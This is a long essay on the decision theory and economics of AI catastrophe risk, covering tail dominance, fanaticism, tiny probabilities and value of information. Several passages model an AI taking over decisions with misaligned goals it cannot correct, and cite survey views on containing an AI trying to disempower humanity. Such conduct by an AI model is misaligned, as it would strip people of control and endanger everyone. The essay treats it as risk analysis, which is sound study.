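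Bounding each person's utility doesn't guarantee a bound for society, however. In one of Millner's examples, a planner adds up the utilities of a mixture of people who differ in risk aversion. Suppose each extra unit of risk aversion makes ruin ten times worse in a person's own estimation. If the number of people at each level falls less than tenfold per unit, the few most risk-averse people dominate the sum, which is infinite even though each person regards ruin as a finite loss.

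### The same effect in discount rates

Weitzman described a milder case in 1998, arguing that uncertainty about interest rates should lead people to discount the distant future at the lowest rate they think possible. Suppose the right rate for the next 200 years is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A $1 million benefit at the end of that period is worth about $135,000 today at 1% and 83 cents at 7%. Its expected present value is about $67,700, equivalent to discounting at a single rate of 1.35%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give $335.

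The low rate dominates because the high rate discounts a distant benefit to almost nothing. Over ten years the equivalent single rate is 3.6%, close to the average of the two rates, and over a thousand years it is 1.07%. Even if the 1% rate had a weight of only 5%, the equivalent rate over 200 years would be 2.5%, and the 1% rate would supply practically all of the benefit's expected value. But at a positive rate, $1 million in the future can never be worth more than $1 million today, so its expected present value is always finite.

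### Growth against extinction

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner apply a similar welfare calculation to AI in *The Economics of p(doom)* (revised April 2026). They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Such AI may never arrive, or it may arrive and leave people in charge. If it takes over the important decisions, its goals may conflict with human flourishing from the start. Even if they don't, the AI may be unable to correct them when circumstances change. Either failure leads to doom. If each of these four uncertainties has 50-50 odds, the chance of doom is about 19%, made up of 12.5% from bad goals and 6.25% from goals that cannot be corrected. If everything goes well after a takeover, the economy might grow by 30% a year, compared with 1.75% if people stay in charge.

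Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk of extinction a social planner, a single decision-maker who wants the best for humanity, would accept in exchange for the faster growth. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year, and extinction reduces welfare to zero from then on.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain |
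|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 (their preferred value) | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

The jump between the second and third rows occurs because, when risk aversion is above 1, the utility a person can get from a year's consumption has an upper limit. The published figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum for survival. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people would then already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so even limitless wealth would justify only a small risk. If today's consumption were 100 times the minimum, the same formulas would give an acceptable risk of 6.2% instead of 0.28%. The minimum plays much the same role here as Weitzman's floor does in the climate model, and it is about as hard to estimate.

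The planner would also pay a great deal to make AI safe. At a risk aversion of 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year forever. With a 1% chance of bad goals at the outset and a 1% chance of a fatal failure 50 years later, the figure is about 25%. These shares are less drastic than they sound because income grows by 30% a year, so someone who gives up seven-eighths of it is back at the starting level in about seven years. The figures are also for removing the risk entirely, and nobody knows whether any amount of research could do that. Still, Growiec and Prettner have a good case that spending is too low, since they cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

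Their work builds on papers that the economist Charles Jones published in 2024 and 2025. Jones treats the danger as a single gamble, while Growiec and Prettner allow doom to come later. He too finds that the answer depends on whether utility has a ceiling. If it does, extra consumption soon adds little and staying alive becomes more valuable. He also considers an AI that cures diseases, which changes the calculation because a ceiling on the value of each year does not limit the number of years. Suppose one of the planner's three percentage points of discounting stands for people's yearly risk of dying, and AI halves that risk. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction would rise from 0.28% to about 17%. Forecasts about medicine would then matter far more than forecasts about economic growth.

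### When the optimistic view dominates

At a risk aversion of 0.7, the planner accepts any extinction risk below 100%. Utility then has no upper bound, and at 30% growth it rises faster than the 3% discount rate reduces it, so the good outcome has infinite value. A one-in-a-million chance of that outcome would justify a 99.9999% chance of extinction. This reverses the dismal theorem, in which an infinite expected loss justifies any sacrifice to prevent it, and it is no more credible as advice.

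The same thing happens with finite gains. We can add to the running example an optimistic view with a weight of 5%, which gives a 50% chance that AI does as much good as a permanent catastrophe would do harm. This view accounts for nearly all of the expected gain, just as the pessimistic view accounts for nearly all of the expected harm, and the two amounts are almost equal. Whether AI looks good or bad on balance then depends on whether the pessimistic weight is, say, 5% or 4%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. Anyone who accepts tail dominance as a reason for alarm also has to accept the optimist's version of the argument.

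Two considerations favour the pessimist, though neither is decisive. Diminishing returns to wealth shrink the optimistic tail, as the planner's table shows, but they apply to one person's consumption and not obviously to the number of happy lives. A catastrophe is also permanent, whereas someone who delays a beneficial technology may lose only the years of delay. But people whom AI could have cured would die during those years.

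The size of the harm can also depend on an optimistic view of the future. If extinction is bad partly because it prevents future lives, its harm depends on how many there would have been. Suppose there is a 99% chance that humanity, if it survives, will have another 100 billion people, and a 1% chance that it will have 100 trillion. The expected number is about 1.1 trillion, and 91% of it comes from the unlikely view. In the running example, if the two questions are independent and we leave out the deaths of people alive at the time, about 88% of the expected harm comes from the 0.05% chance that the pessimist is right about AI and the optimist is right about the future.

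### Futures with no expected value

Some philosophers think that a life in the distant future matters as much as one today, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected total. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that people who hold all three views may be unable to rank any options, because the expected value of the future may not exist.

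The problem appears in the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, loses 2 if it comes on the second, wins 8/3 on the third, loses 4 on the fourth, and so on. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, and in this order the sum approaches about 0.69. Adding the same terms in another order can produce any total. Expected value theory gives no reason to prefer one order, so the game has no expected value.

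Nobody expects to play this game, but Wilkinson also has a more serious case, a model of a far future in which humanity has spread into clusters so distant that no disaster in one can reach another. Each cluster is at least as likely to found new ones as to die out. In a simplified version of the model, a future a hundred times larger is only about ten times less likely, so larger futures keep adding more to the expected total than smaller ones do. That total is plus infinity if life in these futures is good on average and minus infinity if it is miserable. Since either could be true, we would have to add the two infinities, and their sum is undefined.

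Someone who gives this model a weight of 0.1% and puts the other 99.9% on well-behaved models still has an undefined expectation, because a mixture inherits the problem from any one of its components. Wilkinson defends the result against several objections. We don't know that endless growth is physically impossible, and every future in the model is finite. The result also holds if some disasters might strike all the clusters at once, as long as there is some chance that they can't. Future people may well be happier than not, but that makes the distribution lopsided without giving it an average.

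The result is absurd if expected value is the only guide, because nobody could then say that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing. Wilkinson thinks a stronger rule for comparing options can probably fix this. Saving the child is easy to rank above doing nothing, because it improves every possible future by the same amount and so makes the total value more likely to pass any given level. Preventing extinction is harder to rank because it makes both wonderful and terrible futures more likely, so neither it nor doing nothing has the better chance of passing every level.

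### Extinction as a finite loss

Counting extinction as a very large but finite loss avoids all of these infinities. In the running example, counting only the eight billion people now alive gives about 208 million expected deaths, 200 million of them from the pessimistic view. Millner suggests a rule that also includes future people. He points out that a model with zero consumption and an unchanged population makes no sense, since those people would be dead. Under his rule, a population's value is its size times the amount by which its average well-being exceeds a fixed level. An extinct population has a value of zero, so the harm of extinction is the value of the lives that would otherwise have followed, which is finite as long as the expected future is finite.

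If the possible loss is finite, the pessimistic view can be ignored at a small enough weight. Even if its catastrophe is a million times worse than the benign view's, the pessimistic view stops dominating the running example at a weight of about two in a billion. Raising the limit on the harm a thousandfold changes the odds as much as raising a small weight a thousandfold, so anyone who proposes a limit has to defend it as carefully as the weight.

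It may be possible to estimate the size of losses short of extinction. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn against inferring future AI risks only from past experience, because many possible harms have never happened and nobody has thought of some of them. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of imaginary AI disasters and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, including medical claims from workers within range. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since people can give more weight to a vague dread than to a specific story in which every step has to be plausible.

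## Tiny probabilities and the charge of fanaticism

Someone can accept all the numbers in the running example and still refuse to act on them. A 5% weight on the pessimistic view leaves a 95% chance that the view is wrong, so a burdensome precaution based on it would probably achieve nothing. Critics call the expected-harm argument for such a precaution fanatical, because the same arithmetic seems to justify giving up almost anything for a remote possibility.

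### Two decisions

In *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, titotal gives two cases in which following the arithmetic looks absurd. In the first, an inventor has built a planet-sized hypnosis device. If someone is running our universe as a simulation, the device is certain to hypnotise them into protecting us for ever, but it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The cosmologist, whose mean estimate of the chance of simulation shutdown is 1 in 230, has five minutes to decide whether to use it, and nobody will ever be able to build another. By his estimate, using it cuts the chance of disaster to 1 in 1,000. But he has never seen any evidence of simulators, and titotal would not use the device.

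Most people would probably agree, but neither probability in this case is tiny, and the loss is the same on both sides. If astronomers had measured a 1 in 230 chance that an asteroid would wipe us out, and a rocket could deflect it with a 1 in 1,000 risk of the same result, launching the rocket would be sensible. But the cosmologist's figure rests on a 1% weight he had no reason to choose. If he gave the range above 10% a weight of 0.1%, his total would fall to about 0.08%, and the device would be more dangerous than the simulators. The case is a good reason to distrust a weight chosen without evidence, but a weaker reason to distrust a mean whose weights have some evidence behind them.

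In the second case, every country except the United States has agreed to stop anyone from building very large AI systems. The United States starts building one anyway, to cure cancer and other diseases. The other countries threaten to bomb Silicon Valley, and the United States threatens nuclear war. Charlie, who must decide whether to strike, is 99% sure that AI risk is nonsense but gives a 1% chance to the argument that the new system would kill everyone. Titotal thinks expected value favours the strike, as long as a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction, but that Charlie would be crazy to order it.

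Whether expected value favours the strike depends on the risk of war and on whose lives Charlie counts. A 1% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If the strike had a 10% chance of starting a war that killed two billion, it would cause 200 million expected deaths, so expected value would favour holding back. The strike has the higher expected value if the chance of war is below about 4%, or if he also counts the people whom extinction would prevent from being born. With 100 billion of them, the expected loss from leaving the system alone rises to about a billion lives. Much of the case for striking therefore depends on the size of the future as well as on the 1%. Charlie might also think it wrong to bomb civilians whatever the probabilities are, and that objection wouldn't depend on the chance of extinction being small.

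### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

People often make sacrifices that will probably turn out to be pointless. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes Kayla, who has a slight cough that is almost certainly an allergy. She skips her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there and the cough might be COVID-19. Her choice is reasonable because the possible loss is much larger than the sacrifice, and the chance of it is small but not absurdly small.

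Fanaticism is a much stronger claim. For harms, Russell defines it as the view that for any finite loss *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite loss *y* so large that accepting *x* for certain is better than facing a probability *p* of *y*. The positive version replaces losses with goods. The probability is fixed first, and the loss can then be as large as needed. Kayla could agree to skip a party because of a 1% risk without agreeing that a large enough disaster would justify skipping it at odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

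*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) states the objection about as forcefully as any critic, although it ends up accepting fanaticism. A donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Expected value theory, the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value, favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the nets would save a billion people.

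Wilkinson doubts that the feeling of absurdity is good evidence, since people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results seem a good reason to distrust an instinct to treat a few per cent as zero, but they give no positive reason to accept a gamble with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

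Positronium is a modern version of Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward outweighs the finite sacrifice of believing in God. Thorstad borrows the usual reply, that there are many possible gods. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay that defends concern about AI, gives the example of a god who hides to test people's scepticism and punishes everyone who believes. Without a reason to think one god more likely than another, the possible rewards and punishments don't help anyone decide whether to believe.

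Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2009, needs no infinite reward. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you many times over tomorrow. If you put the chance that he will keep his word at one in a trillion, he raises the offer. You may trust him less as the promise grows, but if your trust falls only tenfold each time the promise grows a thousandfold, he eventually gets the wallet. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" reply modelled on the many gods objection to Pascal's wager, which they say requires no change to classical decision theory. Paying the stranger gives you a tiny chance of a vast reward, but so do countless other uses of the money that nobody is advertising.

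The reply works when there is no reason to favour a possibility over its opposites. For AI, the opposite of the pessimistic view is the optimistic one, and people can look for evidence that favours one over the other.

### Where the AI argument falls

Tail dominance doesn't need a growing harm. If the catastrophe is the death of everyone now alive, its size is fixed, and the pessimistic view's contribution to the expected harm shrinks in proportion to its weight. Fanaticism requires the imagined harm to grow faster than its probability shrinks. Here is the running example at three weights, with eight billion deaths in any catastrophe:

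| Weight on the pessimistic view | Chance that it is right and catastrophe follows | Expected deaths it contributes | Its share of the total | How many times worse its catastrophe must be to supply half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 40 | 200 million | 96% | It already supplies more |
| 0.1% | 1 in 2,000 | 4 million | 33% | 2 |
| One in a billion | 1 in 2 billion | 4 | 0.00005% | 2 million |

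The probability in the first row is much too large for a Pascal's wager. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that people reason about 1% and 10% chances all the time. About 1% of Americans are in prison or jail, for example, and about 1% of people worldwide speak Korean as their native language. The author doubts that AI will cause extinction within ten years and would say perhaps 1% if forced to pick a number, but still thinks that is far too high for a technology that companies are free to develop.

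People ordinarily take precautions against risks smaller than the one in the second row. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, quoted by Thorstad, note that someone who cycles 35 miles or drives 500 has about a one in a million risk of dying, and that it isn't fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. A 1 in 2,000 chance is 500 times larger. The pessimistic view no longer dominates at this weight, but it would still be a reason for some caution.

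In the third row, the chance is 2,000 times smaller than the cyclist's, and the benign view contributes about eight million expected deaths, compared with four expected deaths from the pessimistic view. For the two views to contribute equally, the pessimistic view's catastrophe would have to cause 16 quadrillion deaths.

One way to tell the two kinds of reasoning apart is to ask how small a weight would stop the pessimistic view from governing the decision. Someone who answers "about 0.2%" is relying on tail dominance with a fixed harm. Someone who can't name a figure, because the future might always be larger than we thought, is doing what the mugger does. Both may currently give the pessimistic view 5% and support the same policies, so their conclusions alone won't show which reasoning they used.

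### What one donor or government can change

A catastrophe can be fairly likely even if any one person has almost no chance of averting it. A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* who works in AI safety thinks this is the best argument for comparing a career in the field to Pascal's mugging.

A government's chance of averting a catastrophe need not be tiny. Suppose that, on the pessimistic view, strict rules for AI developers would lower the risk from 50% to 45%. If that view gets a weight of 5%, the rules have a 1 in 400 chance of averting a catastrophe. A company whose own precautions made a tenth as much difference would have a 1 in 4,000 chance. If the weight were one in a billion, the government's chance would be 1 in 20 billion, and the rules would be hard to justify on these grounds.

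Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill everyone alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents a child's death for about $3,710. Counting only people now alive, the foundation's bed nets therefore save more than three times as many lives per dollar. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the AI spending would save about three times as many as the nets. At 1 in 100,000, the two would be equal if averting the catastrophe saved 27 billion lives, which includes only a few future generations. These comparisons don't assume an astronomically large future, but they depend heavily on a probability that nobody can measure.

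Suppose $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. If the effect is proportional to the money, a gift of $1,000 has a 1 in 100 billion chance. A donor might decide to ignore so small a number, but if a million donors did so, they would withhold the whole $1 billion. It seems wrong that the decision should depend on whether people consider the money as one sum or as separate gifts.

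The philosopher Bradley Monton argues for ignoring such chances on grounds that do not depend on how people divide the money. Maximising expected value works well over a long run of gambles, but we live only once and face too few long shots for them to average out. Wilkinson replies that this may hold for a person's own life, but the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, so a policy of taking good long shots can work well across all of them. This reply applies better to thousands of unrelated gambles than to a million gifts to AI safety, which succeed or fail largely together, so the donors are jointly funding one gamble with a 99.999% chance of failure.

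The probabilities get much smaller when the case depends on the very distant future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's paper on the epistemic challenge to longtermism describes a model in which humanity spreads through space and its population grows with the cube of time. Later events may wipe out the effects of an action taken today. Suppose there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that such events are as rare as one in a million years, and at least a one in a million chance that the average star comes to support 10²⁵ lives at once. In this model, the expected value of trying to improve the far future is then more than a hundred billion times that of a good intervention in the present.

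If the two possibilities are independent, the chance that both are true is one in a billion, before accounting for whether the action would work. Tarsney concludes that the difficulty of predicting the far future is a serious but not fatal problem for longtermism, provided that we are willing to follow expected value in every case. This conditional result matters for AI mainly when the estimated size of the harm depends on the far future. At a weight of 5%, the 200 million expected deaths among people now alive don't depend on that result.

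### The devil's bargains

It is hard to hold consistently that probabilities stop mattering once they are small enough. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap seems worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

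There are three ways to respond. On a reckless theory, every swap is an improvement, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a timid theory, at some point a slight increase in risk outweighs any improvement in the prize, however large. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find all three unattractive.

The same sequence works for harms. A 99.9% chance of ten million deaths seems worse than a million certain deaths, and a 99.8% chance of a hundred million seems worse still. After 20,000 steps, someone who agreed each time would have to prefer a million certain deaths to a 1 in 500 million chance of an unimaginable number. But if only eight billion people can die, the sequence ends after the third step, when the harm is a billion deaths and the probability is still 99.7%. A fixed harm therefore doesn't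 produce this version of the paradox.

### Ignoring small chances

Some thinkers would treat any probability below a certain limit as zero. By Thorstad's account, the Marquis de Condorcet put the limit around 1 in 100,000 and Émile Borel at one in a million, while Monton puts it at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in two quadrillion. These limits would not remove the AI argument if the pessimistic view has a weight of 5%, because it then contributes a 1 in 40 chance of catastrophe, which is 2,500 times Condorcet's limit. The weight would have to fall below 1 in 50,000 before his limit excluded the argument. At a weight of one in a billion, the chance is below Condorcet's and Borel's limits but still a million times Monton's.

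The limits have more effect on actions. The billion-dollar programme, with a 1 in 100,000 chance, is about at Condorcet's limit and ten times Borel's. A single $1,000 gift is below both but well above Monton's. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she argues that ignoring small probabilities would not defeat longtermism. Thorstad thinks it might, because multiplying the chances of several uncertain claims can give a product below even Monton's limit.

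A simple cut-off also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. If the 2.5% chance of a catastrophe on the pessimistic view is spread evenly over the roughly 27,000 days left in this century, each day's chance is just under one in a million. Someone who followed Borel's limit and listed the days separately could ignore the risk on every one of them. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that rules for ignoring improbable states can't avoid depending on how people divide them.

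Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair called tail discounting, which orders an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at either end if their combined probability is below the limit, except to break ties. Splitting a catastrophe into days then makes no difference, because the days are next to each other at the bad end and their probabilities add up. But there is still an absurd jump at the limit. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, a chance of human extinction slightly below it counts as less bad than a chance of one death slightly above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either leads back to verdicts much like the fanatic's or makes preferences circular, and that letting the limit vary with context doesn't help.

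### Limits on value, and a weaker rule

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If no loss is worse than *M*, a probability *p* of disaster can justify a guaranteed sacrifice of at most *p* × *M*, which becomes negligible when *p* is small enough. For an expected utility maximiser, such a limit is the only way to avoid recklessness. A limit set at the loss of everyone now alive would leave the 5% row of the table unchanged and would rule out any appeal to 16 quadrillion future lives.

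Beckstead and Thomas use a coin toss to illustrate a problem with limiting how good an outcome can be. Option A gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close to the best possible outcome, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra 70 orders of magnitude of happiness, and A is better. They find limits on badness even less plausible, because additional years of suffering don't seem to get less bad as they accumulate.

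A more modest approach drops expected value and ranks options only by stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. It is very hard to deny that a dominating option is better. This approach also seems to avoid fanaticism, because it does not rank a certain good against a long shot. The certain good is more likely to reach modest levels of value, and the long shot is more likely to reach enormous ones.

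The ranking can change once we include uncertainty about the rest of the world. Suppose we must choose between saving one life for certain and a one in a million chance of saving an enormous number, and we are very unsure how much value exists elsewhere in the universe. Saving the one life lifts the total past a given level only if the rest of the world falls short of that level by one life or less. The long shot, if it succeeds, can lift the total past that level from much further below. If the uncertainty is wide enough and has fat enough tails, the long shot is more likely to reach any given level, so it dominates.

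A Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with fat tails, is enough to favour the long shot if its width is at least the certain gain divided by the small probability, here a million lives. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough to favour many long shots with probabilities down to one in a billion, and probably lower. A rule that looked too weak to be fanatical would then recommend choices that most people would call fanatical. But the argument depends on uncertainty about the total value of the universe, so it persuades only those who think that this total should guide their choices.

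### Egypt, the Indus Valley and a rigged lottery

Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must let irrelevant facts affect their decisions. If total value has a limit, for instance, the importance of helping someone today depends on how close the world is to that limit, and so partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. An anti-fanatic can avoid this by requiring that adding the same fixed value to every outcome never changes how options are ranked, but the argument from background uncertainty then creates another problem.

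Suppose we are uncertain how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. An anti-fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance must prefer the long shot while the facts are unknown, but also knows that, whatever archaeologists discovered, the long shot would turn out no better than the certain good. It seems irrational to hold a preference that you know any further information would remove, so Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism.

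Russell thinks that this argument and a similar one by Beckstead and Thomas prove too much. Beckstead and Thomas's argument assumes that if one option is better than another nearby, adding the same events in a distant galaxy to both can't change which is better. In its general form, this idea, called separability, leads to a contradiction. Suppose lottery W creates 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case, so W is better than either. By separability, W here and a copy of W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

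Suppose a coin flip determines how the outcomes of X and Y line up with those of W. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, they swap. X and Y each still have the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly twice as many lives as W. Two copies of W create the same number, so the pair can't also be worse than those two copies.

Russell finds that a version of separability restricted to lotteries with finitely many outcomes does support fanaticism, but it is hard to see why anyone should accept the restricted version but not the general one. The principle behind the Indus Valley argument has the same problem. Its general form, combined with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

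Fanaticism also has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. They imagine a future society that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and is right. It can build a utopia or keep researching ways to create infinite value. If it is reckless, it will probably use nearly all its resources on research that never succeeds. Wilkinson adds that if value has no limit, the expected value of every real option may be undefined.

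Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti‐fanaticism*, argues that satisfying all the intuitions against fanaticism requires giving up one of three very plausible principles, such as the principle that preferences should never be circular. The philosophical debate therefore gives little support for dismissing AI risk just by calling the argument fanatical. It also gives little support to arguments that need a one in a billion chance to count in full, since no existing theory handles such chances well.

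### Uncertainty about how to decide

Someone who can't settle this debate might divide their confidence between expected value theory and a rule that ignores small chances. Tail dominance can then reappear when they average across the two. Suppose they put 99% confidence in a rule that ignores anything below 1 in 100,000 and 1% in expected value theory. They must choose between saving one life for certain and a one in a million chance of saving *N* lives. If both theories measure value in lives, the certain option is worth 1 under either. The gamble is worth nothing under the cut-off rule and *N*/1,000,000 under expected value theory, so its average worth is *N*/100,000,000. It wins once *N* is more than 100 million, which is a hundred times the threshold under expected value theory alone.

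Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result. Suppose a person maximises expected utility and never goes against a ranking on which all the theories they take seriously agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight above zero. If even one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so any confidence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless.

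Thorstad quotes a blogger who concludes that anyone unsure about fanaticism "should mostly behave as a fanatic". Thorstad's objection to repeated appeals to small probabilities also applies here if the stakes are finite, but an unlimited prize can always make up for the lost expected value.

The second-level argument has much less extreme implications when the harm is fixed. No more than eight billion people can be saved, so the gamble in the example is worth at most 80 lives after the 1% discount. If its chance of success were one in a trillion, it would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of a life, and the person should save the one life that is certain.

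Some philosophers avoid the result by refusing to average theories. One proposal, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be right. This prevents a 1% credence in expected value theory from determining the decision, but it creates an abrupt threshold of its own. Someone with 51% credence in the cut-off rule and 49% in expected value theory would ignore the one in a million chance however many lives were at stake, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse the decision. Other philosophers doubt that there are any interesting rules about how to act when we are unsure which values are correct.

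## Whether decisions should follow the weight or the mean

Two people can agree on every figure in the running example and still give a government opposite advice. One cites the 95% weight on the benign view and recommends carrying on as normal. The other cites the mixture mean and recommends treating AI like any other 2.6% risk of catastrophe. For some choices the mean is enough, but others also depend on the weight and the two conditional risks used to calculate the mean.

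### One precaution at a fixed price

Suppose the government can pay 1% of what is at stake for a precaution that would remove the risk completely, whichever view is right. If a catastrophe would destroy everything at stake, doing nothing has an expected loss of 2.6%, so buying the precaution is better by about 1.6 percentage points.

If the government does nothing because we are 95% likely to be in the benign world, it accepts an expected loss of 2.6% to save 1%. It would probably waste its money by acting, since in the benign world it would pay 1% to avoid a 0.1% risk. That wastes 0.9%, or 0.855% when weighted by the 95% chance of being in that world. But in the pessimistic world it would pay 1% to avoid a 50% risk, which saves 49%, or 2.45% when weighted by the 5% chance of being in that world.

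Expected utility theory uses only the mean here, because the precaution has the same effect whichever view is correct. A government that knew for certain that the risk was 2.6% would face the same choice, just as the friend's coin and the laboratory's coin are equivalent for a bet on one flip.

The mean also determines whether the precaution is worth its price, which can't be settled by tail dominance alone. The precaution is worth buying only if the pessimistic view has a weight above about 1.8%. At a weight of 1%, that view still accounts for 83% of the expected harm, but the mean is 0.6%, so the government should not pay for the precaution.

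### Finding out first

Froolow objected to acting on a mean in this way, comparing it to buying trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per person. In the running example, the risk is either 50% or 0.1%, not the mean of 2.6%. This doesn't affect whether to buy a precaution that works equally well in both worlds, but it matters if the government can find out which world it is in before it buys.

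Suppose research could settle the question in time, with a 5% chance of confirming the pessimistic view. If it did, the government would buy the precaution for 1% of what is at stake. Otherwise it would do nothing and accept a 0.1% risk. The expected loss is 0.05% + 0.095%, or about 0.15%, compared with 1% for buying the precaution at once. The research is therefore worth up to about 0.85% of what is at stake. This is its value of information, the expected improvement from answering the question before deciding. If the risk were 2.6% on every view, the mean would be the same but the research would be worth nothing.

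Information is worth most when the price of the precaution is close to the mean. At a price of 2.6%, the research is worth about 2.4%. At 10%, when the government would otherwise do nothing, it is worth 2%. At 0.05%, it is worth nothing, because the government would buy the precaution even on the benign view.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* says that finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world could be worth trillions of dollars, because it could spare us from building safety infrastructure we don't need. People might give up much of the economic benefit of AI in a high-risk world, while in a low-risk one they might treat AI like natural pandemics, trusting countries to be sensible and spending heavily if an outbreak occurs. The essay also says that it hardly matters at present whether the risk is 1% or 10%, since so many cheap and effective measures still lack funding. Both claims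 can be true, because research can save money on expensive precautions but is little help in deciding on cheap ones.

Froolow suggests studying how easy it is to give AI its makers' goals, and whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower humanity. In the essay's model, a 60% chance of containing such an AI would make a safe world very likely. The experts in Froolow's survey differed most from the other respondents on containment. They put the chance that an AI would grow powerful enough to disempower humanity at 75.9%, while the average across all respondents was 57.0%.

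Real research will rarely settle the matter. The imperfect test described earlier finds dangerous behaviour 60% of the time if the pessimistic view is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. A clean result lowers the mean to 1.4%, still above the precaution's 1% cost, so the government would buy the precaution whatever the test found. The test is therefore worth nothing to this decision, even though it provides evidence. If the precaution cost 2%, a clean result would change the decision, and the test would be worth about 0.5%.

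Waiting for an answer is also risky if the catastrophe could happen in the meantime. In the running example, even perfect research is worth waiting for only if the chance of catastrophe during the wait is below about 17% on the pessimistic view. The calculation assumes the government does nothing while it waits, and an intermediate policy may be better.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses one such course. In its model a technology is either good or bad, and a regulator starts with a probability that it is bad, much like the weight *w*. People can learn more by scaling the technology up, which they cannot undo, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The firm that controls the technology is more eager to scale up than society is, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain. It also knows at least as much as the regulator.

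Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best policy is a speed limit that changes with the evidence. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology, forbids the firm to go faster and charges nothing for going slower. An eager firm will go slower than the limit only if it has learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open, and society benefits from that caution. This policy gives the best guarantee across everything the firm might know or want, but it still depends on the regulator's starting probability. A regulator who started at one in a million would set a very different limit from one who started at 5%.

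### Actions that help more in one world

Few real measures would remove the risk on both views. The value of a measure is the amount by which it lowers the mean, which is

*w* × (reduction in *q*) + (1 − *w*) × (reduction in *b*)

Halving the benign risk, from 0.1% to 0.05%, lowers the mean by 0.0475 percentage points, while cutting the pessimistic risk by a hundredth, from 50% to 49.5%, lowers it by only 0.025 points. The benign-world measure is nearly twice as valuable, although only 4% of the expected harm comes from that world. To match it, a measure for the pessimistic world would have to cut the risk there by 1.9%, to about 49%.

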